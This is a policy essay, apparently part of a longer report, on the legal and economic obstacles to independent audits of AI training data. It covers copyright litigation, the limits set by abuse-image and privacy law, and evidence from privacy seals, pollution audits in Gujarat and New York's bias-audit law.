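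The settlement set no precedent, and courts disagree about whether training on copyrighted work is lawful. In *Thomson Reuters v. Ross*, Thomson Reuters, which owns the legal database Westlaw, sued Ross, a start-up that had built a rival search tool. Ross had trained the tool on questions and answers that a contractor wrote using Westlaw's headnotes, short summaries of points of law. The trial judge compared 2,830 headnotes with the training questions and found that Ross had infringed the copyright in 2,243. In 2026 the Third Circuit, the appeals court for Delaware, New Jersey and Pennsylvania, affirmed that the headnotes were original enough for copyright and rejected Ross's fair-use defence, according to Ashurst Perkins Coie's *Third Circuit affirms copyright in Westlaw headnotes and rejects fair use defense*.

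Ross's tool found existing judgments and did not generate text, and it competed directly with the source of its data, so a developer of a general chatbot can argue that its case is different. Another federal judge ruled for Meta on fair use, and the 13 authors in that case asked to appeal because of the conflicting decisions, according to Law360's *Meta AI Order Offers Novel Question For 9th Circ., Authors Say*. Until higher courts settle the question, a developer can't know whether a list of the books it used would be evidence against it.

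An audit can weaken a developer's legal position. If an auditor tells a developer that its corpus contains 10,000 pirated novels and the developer goes on using them, the novelists can argue that it infringed knowingly, which would raise the maximum statutory damages for each work from $30,000 to $150,000. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise against commissioning the audit, or have the law firm commission it so that the findings are privileged, and in either case no findings would reach the public.

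Poor records carry risks as well. A company that expects a lawsuit has to preserve relevant evidence, and a judge can punish it for destroying any. OpenAI deleted two book datasets before it released ChatGPT. It says it had stopped using them, but authors have spent years trying to obtain its internal messages about the deletion. A developer without records also can't prove it had a licence. The law discourages developers from creating a detailed record more than it encourages them to destroy one, but either way, an auditor has no detailed record to examine.

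### Where did the training happen?

Getty Images sued Stability AI in London, alleging that the company had copied millions of its photographs to train Stable Diffusion. During the trial in June 2025, Getty dropped its claim about training because it had no evidence that the training took place in Britain. In November 2025 the High Court ruled that the finished model was not itself an illegal copy, because it doesn't store the photographs. Getty won only a narrow trademark claim, because some early versions of the model had generated images with Getty's watermark.

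The same corpus could be lawful in one country and infringing in another, so an auditor who certifies that data has a lawful origin needs to specify which country's law applies and find out where the developer copied the data. Under a recital to the EU AI Act, developers that sell in the EU should follow EU copyright rules wherever they train, so that they gain no advantage from training where the rules are looser. But recitals explain a law and don't create duties of their own.

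Where a corpus is stored also affects who can audit it. A British regulator can't send inspectors into a data centre in Texas, but Parliament could make access to the corpus a condition of selling the model in Britain.

### How authors and newspapers searched OpenAI's data

Courts regularly let one company's experts examine another's secrets. A protective order restricts who may see the material and what they may do with it, and anyone who breaks it risks punishment for contempt. In 2024, lawyers for Paul Tremblay, Sarah Silverman and other authors agreed with OpenAI on such rules, and the court adopted them.

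The inspection took place at OpenAI's office in San Francisco. The authors' representatives signed confidentiality agreements and a visitors' log, and worked on a secured computer with no internet connection. They could not bring recording devices into the room. They could take notes but not copy the training data into them.

In their own case against OpenAI, The New York Times and the Daily News instead searched its datasets on two virtual machines, remote computers that OpenAI set up for the purpose. Their lawyers and experts spent more than 150 hours looking for copied articles in the first three weeks of November 2024. Then OpenAI's engineers erased the programs and search results on one of the machines. OpenAI recovered much of the data, but without the original folder structure and many of the file names, so the newspapers couldn't use it to show where their articles had appeared.

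The newspapers said they had no reason to think this was deliberate. OpenAI blamed a change the newspapers had requested to the machine's settings, and denied that any files were lost. Either way, the experts had to repeat a week's work because the company under inspection controlled their equipment. A professional auditor should insist on keeping search results where the developer can't alter them.

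These inspections are the best evidence that a frontier developer can open its training data to an opponent without publishing it. They depended on the newspapers having a large archive of their own text to search for, money for experts, and a judge who could settle disputes. The court's rules limited the inspections to matters relevant to the lawsuit, so nobody checked whether the data was accurate or poisoned. The detailed findings stay confidential unless they come out in court, so they are of little use to a hospital choosing a chatbot.

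Without an inspection, the other side has to trust the developer's account. In a copyright case against Meta, the company identified only nine magazine issues, spanning 17 years, that it had used for training. The judge told Meta's lawyer that this number "seems rather fanciful", according to Law360's *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave Judge Doubtful*.

### Images an auditor may not look at

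A secure room protects trade secrets but does not remove the legal risk of handling child sexual abuse material. In the United States it is a crime to knowingly possess such images or to access them with intent to view them, and the law has no general exception for auditors. Someone who promptly destroys the images or reports them to the police has a defence, but only if they had fewer than three. British law accepts a "legitimate reason" for possession, but the defendant has to prove it.

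Auditors therefore match hashes, as Thiel did with LAION-5B, and leave an authorised body to confirm the matches. But organisations restrict access to their hash lists, partly so that offenders can't test images against them. An auditor can use a classifier to find images that aren't on the lists, but someone with legal authority then has to look at what it flags. The organisations with that authority have few staff to do this and already receive enormous numbers of reports.

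Legislators have proposed safe harbours, which would protect people from liability if they follow set rules. The PROACTIV AI Data Act, a 2025 US Senate bill, would have the standards agency NIST write voluntary guidance on screening training data for abuse images, and would give limited protection to developers who follow it. In November 2025, the British government proposed letting authorised developers and child-protection organisations test whether models can generate such images. The British proposal would reduce the legal risk of testing models but would not by itself authorise anyone to inspect a corpus.

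### Personal data and confidential licences

Under the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, even reading someone's personal data counts as processing it, so an auditor needs a legal basis to do so and a further justification for sensitive data such as health records. In the medicines example, the seller removed customers' names from the 30,000 stolen answers, but a question might still mention a rare illness and a small town. The auditor would have to read such questions to check whether they identify anyone.

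The usual precautions are to work on the developer's premises, look at no more than the task requires, and take away only totals. Auditors can also replace names with codes, but software misses many identifying details in ordinary prose, and a privacy auditor needs to see those details. The GDPR gives national data protection authorities a stronger power to demand all the personal data they need for an investigation, but they can't use it to check whether medical advice is correct.

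American courts have ordered disclosure despite privacy concerns. In the newspapers' case, a judge ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million de-identified ChatGPT conversations, although the company objected that most had nothing to do with the lawsuit. These were outputs rather than training data, but a corpus that includes users' chats would raise the same privacy issue.

Contracts are another obstacle. A textbook publisher that licenses its text to a developer may forbid the developer to show the text to anyone else, or even to reveal the price and terms. The developer would then need the publisher's permission before an auditor could read the books or the licence. Getting permission from one publisher is easy, but a developer with 500 suppliers may have 500 different confidentiality clauses. New contracts could include a right to show the material to an independent auditor.

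Many confidentiality clauses already allow disclosure required by law. The GDPR also allows data processing that is necessary to meet a legal obligation under EU or national law. A legal mandate would therefore remove some obstacles that voluntary audits face, although it would need to state clearly what the auditor may see.

### What a safe harbour could cover

The best-known proposal for protecting outside researchers is *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, a 2024 paper by Shayne Longpre and colleagues. They asked developers to promise not to sue researchers or suspend their accounts for testing models in good faith. Such a promise would protect someone who extracts a memorised passage from a chatbot, even if the company's terms of service forbid it. But it would give researchers no right to see the training data, and it couldn't protect them from prosecution or lawsuits by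 others.

Developers would want protection too, so that copyright owners couldn't use an honest audit against them in court. Congress could make audit reports inadmissible in copyright cases. Some American states passed similar laws for companies that audit their own pollution. The federal Environmental Protection Agency opposed those laws because they can hide evidence of wrongdoing, and novelists and other copyright owners would object for the same reason.

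The agency's own policy is a better model. It reduces penalties for companies that find a violation themselves, report it promptly and fix it, but doesn't make the evidence secret. A copyright version could cap damages for a developer that lets an independent auditor search its corpus, tells the affected authors and pays them. The cap would have to be low enough to encourage developers to find out what is in their data, but high enough that they wouldn't treat it as a cheap licence to use pirated books.

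## Would a mandate produce auditors worth trusting?

A law could remove most of these legal obstacles and still produce worthless audits. The audited company normally chooses and pays the auditor, so an auditor who finds too many problems may lose the client. Experience in other markets suggests that a mandate can create demand for audits, but that their honesty depends on who picks the auditor and whether anyone checks the work.

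### When a seal is informative

In 1970 the economist George Akerlof explained what can happen when sellers know more about quality than buyers do. He used the example of used cars, but the argument also applies to datasets. Suppose half the medical datasets on sale are good and worth $100,000 to a chatbot developer, and half are bad and worth $20,000. A developer who can't tell them apart will pay at most the average, $60,000. If a good dataset costs $80,000 to make, honest vendors stop selling and only the bad datasets remain.

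A certificate can bring the honest vendors back. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, uses Bayes' rule to show that good applicants must be more likely than bad ones to get the seal. If 90% of good datasets and 30% of bad ones get it, three in four sealed datasets are good. A developer would then pay up to $80,000 for one, which just covers the honest vendor's costs. If 90% of both kinds get it, the seal carries no information. If bad vendors are keener to apply, so that 90% of them but only 50% of good vendors hold the seal, a sealed dataset is more likely to be bad than good.

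### How a lenient certifier wins customers

Now suppose ten vendors want a seal, three of them have bad data, and two firms issue seals that buyers can't tell apart.

| | Careful certifier | Lenient certifier |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of each audit | $20,000 | $5,000 |
| Vendors it would pass | 7 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Price | At least $20,000 | $15,000 |
| Clients | None | 10 |
| Annual profit | None | $100,000 |

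Even without bribery, the three bad vendors choose the lenient firm because the careful one would fail them, and the seven good vendors choose it because it is cheaper.

Suppose a regulator then rechecks a share *q* of certificates at random and fines the certifier an amount *F* for each bad dataset it finds the certifier passed. The lenient firm's expected fine averages 0.3*qF* per client across its ten clients, so it must charge at least $5,000 + 0.3*qF* to break even. It can no longer undercut the careful firm once *qF* exceeds $50,000. If the regulator rechecks one certificate in five, the fine must exceed $250,000.

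The good vendors now switch, but the three bad ones still want a seal. If a seal brings each of them $100,000 a year in profit, the lenient firm can survive on those three clients alone. To drive it out of business, the recheck rate times the fine (*qF*) has to exceed $95,000. At the same recheck rate, that requires a fine of more than $475,000. If the fine stays at $250,000, the regulator has to recheck more than 38% of certificates.

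These figures hold only if a recheck always finds the fault. A second auditor who samples 4,000 of a billion documents has only about a 0.1% chance of catching any of 250 poisoned ones. The fine would then have to be about $475 million, which no small specialist could pay. Fines can keep auditors honest about common faults and missing records, but not about rare faults that a second auditor would probably miss too.

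### What happened with privacy seals

In the 2000s many websites displayed a privacy seal from TRUSTe or from BBBOnLine, a branch of the Better Business Bureau. Edelman compared about half a million popular sites using data from SiteAdvisor, a company that tested websites automatically. Its software entered a new email address in each sign-up form to see how much junk mail followed, and installed downloads on virtual computers to look for spyware.

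| Seal | Untrustworthy sites among those with it | Untrustworthy sites among those without it |
|---|---|---|
| TRUSTe | 50 of 924 (5.4%) | 13,148 of 528,457 (2.5%) |
| BBBOnLine | 3 of 287 (1.0%) | 13,196 of 529,094 (2.5%) |

Edelman found that a site with TRUSTe's seal was more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as one without it. Certified sites still did worse when he accounted for popularity and type of site, and when he looked only at sites with downloads or sign-up forms. One certified company, Direct Revenue, made advertising software disguised as a printer driver to avoid removal.

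TRUSTe charged up to $7,999 a year and relied mainly on what applicants said about themselves. It had revoked two certificates in ten years. It had received 3,416 complaints since January 2003 and decided that none required a site to change anything.

In reply to the study, TRUSTe (2006) said that 12% of applicants failed and that every certified site had to make changes before certification. That may well be true, but a certifier can correct the wording of every client's privacy policy and still certify sites that send junk mail. A better defence is that SiteAdvisor tested for things the seal didn't cover, but Edelman, who disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, thinks users took the seal as a sign of good conduct in general. In 2014 TRUSTe agreed to pay $200,000 to settle federal charges that it had skipped more than 1,000 annual reviews of certified sites.

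Edelman credits BBBOnLine's better result to its closer evaluation of applicants, which is plausible, but three bad sites are too few to prove it. Among sites with downloads or forms, those with BBBOnLine's seal were slightly less trustworthy than those without it, though that could also be chance. The stricter seal didn't prosper either. BBBOnLine had issued only 631 certificates and had a backlog when it closed the programme to new applicants.

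TRUSTe's membership also seems to have got worse over time. None of its 28 members in January 1998 was untrustworthy, compared with 3.4% of 1,554 in January 2006, although Edelman had to judge past members by their later behaviour. He suggests that some users learn slowly, so a certifier can build a reputation on good early clients and then use it to sell certificates to bad ones. Most companies that certify training data are still at that early stage.

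### The pollution audits in Gujarat

The best evidence that better incentives can fix this comes from an experiment in Gujarat, India, which Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) describe in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. Factories there had to hire an auditor every year to measure their pollution. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, and almost nobody checked the readings, even though the regulator could strike off dishonest auditors and no firm could audit a factory for more than three years in a row.

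The researchers worked with the regulator and randomly put about half of 473 factories under new rules for two years.

| | Ordinary audits | Reformed audits |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The factory | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The factory | A central fund |
| Fee | About 24,000 rupees ($480) | 45,000 rupees ($900) in the first year; 35,000 to 52,500 in the second, depending on accuracy |
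| Rechecks that auditors knew about | None | 20% of readings |
| Readings falsely reported as within the legal limit | 29% | About 6% |

A proper audit of a typical textile factory cost about 40,000 rupees. Auditors usually charged much less, so many were probably not taking all the measurements. The honest auditor in the earlier example faces the same pressure on price when a competitor charges less than a proper audit costs.

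Some firms audited factories in both groups at once, and they reported more truthfully on the factories under the new rules. This suggests that the incentives changed auditors' behaviour, not that the reform attracted more honest people. Factories in the reformed group also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. Most of the improvement came from the dirtiest factories, which faced the harshest penalties.

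Duflo and colleagues introduced all parts of the reform at once, so they can't say how much each contributed. They found some non-experimental evidence that paying auditors for accuracy helped. They also argue that the parts depend on each other. Without rechecks, for example, a factory could still pay an assigned auditor on the side. The reform didn't improve participation. About 30% of factories in each group filed no report in the first year, even though the regulator could close them for it.

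Some parts of a training-data audit can be rechecked in the same way as a pollution audit. For example, two auditors who count the images in a corpus that match the same list of hashes should get the same number. But no instrument can measure whether a corpus is "representative", so rechecking that would produce a second opinion, not an error rate. One advantage of rechecking data is that it can be preserved. Emissions vary from day to day, so the Gujarat inspectors had to return quickly, typically within ten days. If a developer has published a fingerprint of its corpus and kept the files, a second auditor can repeat a test on exactly the same data a year later.

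### New York's compulsory bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144 is the closest test so far of a compulsory AI audit. Since July 2023, employers who rely heavily on software to screen job applicants have had to get an independent bias audit every year and publish a summary. The auditor calculates the software's selection rate for each sex and racial group, then divides each rate by that of the group selected most often. If the software advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.8. US regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of discrimination, but the law sets no pass mark.

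*Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) reports that 155 students checked 391 employers and found 18 audits and 13 of the notices that employers must give applicants. The other employers may not have broken the law, because it applies only if the software outweighs every other factor in a decision or overrules human judgement. Employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. An employer can also commission an audit, dislike the result and not publish it. The maximum fine appears to be $547,500 a year, but a discrimination lawsuit could cost far more. AI developers have the same reason to avoid learning that their training data contains pirated books.

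For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues searched for hundreds of hours and had found 116 audits by November 2024. These audits covered about 2% of the Fortune 500. Some employers had replaced an old audit with a new one at the same web address, and the city kept no central collection.

According to Gerchick and colleagues, 96% of the ratios in the audits that Wright's team collected were above 0.8. But many audits lacked data on some applicants' race or sex, which can hide a large disparity. Suppose the software advances 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, a ratio of 0.9, and rejects another 50 people whose sex is unknown. If all 50 were women, the true ratio is 0.6. An auditor of training data could similarly make a developer look better by leaving out every document with no licence record.

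The New York State Comptroller reviewed the city's enforcement in December 2025 and called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city's consumer department relied on complaints, yet 75% of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department. The department found one problem in 32 published audits, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 in the same audits. The department hadn't used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

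According to the Comptroller's newsletter, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the department also had particular trouble finding violations when employers disclosed nothing. The city has agreed to most of the recommendations, but for the first two years an employer that ignored the law was unlikely to be contacted about it.

The Illinois audit law avoids one of these mistakes by covering developers based on their revenue and computing power, not on how they describe their decisions. A state can look up a company's revenue, but it may have to rely on the developer to report its computing power.

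### Who would choose, pay and check the auditor?

The payment rules in the new state laws look more like Gujarat's before the experiment than after it. In Illinois, the developer hires the auditor and can redact the report, even for state officials. The developer must keep the unredacted version for as long as it deploys the model and for five years afterward, according to DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), so investigators might obtain it later. But the state can't routinely recheck an auditor's work without reliable access to the full report.

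California lets recognised verifiers charge the companies they assess "reasonable market rates", provided that the payment doesn't depend on the result. This rule prevents a company from paying for a favourable result, but it wouldn't have stopped the lenient firm in the earlier example, which charged every client the same and still took the whole market. SB 813, as published on CalMatters, also requires the state to write procedures for suspending verifiers, which must consider conflicts of interest and misrepresentation in audit reports. According to CalMatters, AB 1405 will let the public report misconduct by registered auditors, and the state may remove offenders from the register.

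Lawmakers weakened one safeguard in the California register bill before it became law. An earlier version barred auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after an audit. The final law bars them from seeking or accepting such a job only during the audit.

In 2002, Congress created a body that decides which accounting firms may audit public companies, inspects the firms' work and fines them, but it left companies to pay their own auditors. Three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission wanted to make companies change auditors regularly, but Congress didn't adopt the idea. A draft federal bill, the "Great American AI Act", would similarly have the government license and oversee AI verifiers while developers continued to hire them.

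A law could go further and copy the Gujarat scheme. Frontier developers would pay into a fund, and a state agency would set the fee and assign auditors from an approved list. A second team would repeat a fifth of the tests, such as licence checks and samples of documents, and the results would affect the auditor's pay. These safeguards would matter more for frontier AI than for factories because there are so few developers, and an auditor with only two clients would lose half its income by offending one.

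### Access and liability

Local Law 144 puts its duties on employers, but software vendors usually hold the models and data that an audit needs, and auditors have complained that they struggled to get them. A law on training data should therefore put the duty on the developer, which holds the corpus, and also give auditors access to suppliers' records. Without that access, an auditor examining a chatbot trained on the medicines dataset would see the seller's promise but not the contractor's files.

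Auditors also need to face consequences for careless work. Edelman suggests that certifiers should face negligence claims for their worst mistakes, whereas TRUSTe told users in its terms not to rely on its certificates. In Illinois, only the Attorney General can enforce the audit law, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), so a hospital harmed by a careless audit would need grounds to sue under another law.

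Liability protection can also make a lenient audit more attractive. The first AI version of California's SB 813 would have made certification a defence against claims for injury or property damage. A later version would have had courts presume that a certified developer had taken reasonable care. Lawmakers dropped both provisions. If a certificate could save a developer $10 million in damages and 20% of certificates were rechecked, the fine for a false one would have to be about $50 million to offset that saving.

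It would be fairer to hold auditors liable for what they say they did than for anything wrong with a corpus. Unlimited liability would go too far, since no auditor can show that a rare fault is absent. But auditors who report having read 4,000 documents should be liable if they read only 400.

### Are there enough qualified people?

Malackowski and Malackowski (2026), in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, argue that the profession the law calls for doesn't exist. Big accounting firms know how to check a company against its own rules but would have to develop expertise in frontier models. Specialist testing labs have that expertise, but many have research relationships with the developers, and Illinois bars auditors who share a financial interest with the client. Illinois has no licence for these auditors and no board to discipline them. The writers run an AI assurance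 company and would benefit from a larger profession, but their description of the law is accurate.

The Illinois legislator Daniel Didech disagrees about the supply of auditors. In My Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*, he points to a "developing robust ecosystem" of small specialist firms, as well as the large accounting firms. Lawmakers still moved the start date from 2027 to 2028.

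Audits would take fewer people than participants in the debate imply. Reading 4,000 documents in each of 100 languages, at a minute per document, takes about 6,700 hours. That is roughly four years of one person's work, or $670,000 at $100 an hour. About 50 full-time readers could do this every year for a dozen developers. It would be harder to find readers for the languages with the fewest speakers, and harder still to find engineers who understand frontier training but don't hope to work for a frontier developer.

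### Would a mandate protect the largest developers?

Critics argue that mandates entrench the companies that can afford them. A $2 million audit would indeed burden a start-up with $10 million in revenue (20% of it) far more than a developer with $500 million (0.4%). Anthropic and OpenAI both supported the Illinois law, which is consistent with this argument, although they could also have wanted similar rules in every state.

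Some evidence comes from privacy law. Garrett Johnson and colleagues found that within a week of the EU's data protection rules taking effect in 2018, websites used 15% fewer outside technology vendors for EU visitors. They tended to keep the biggest ones, which made the market 17% more concentrated. Most of the effect had faded by the end of the year, but it lasted in advertising.

Illinois exempts developers with revenue of $500 million or less. This protects start-ups but leaves their data unchecked, and a company just above the threshold faces the full cost. A law that set standards for the data could do more to entrench large developers than one that required an audit of records. Large developers have already collected their corpora, while a newcomer would have to build one when websites are blocking crawlers and publishers expect payment.

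The alternative, leaving auditing to the market, has worked when the people paying for the checks would suffer from bad ones. Malackowski and Malackowski give the example of Underwriters Laboratories, which an insurance investigator founded in Chicago in 1894 to test electrical products. Insurers paid when buildings burned down, so they had reason to want strict tests. Nobody in a similar position pays for audits of training data today. Until an insurer or a large customer does, a developer that fears what an auditor might find can choose not to hire one.
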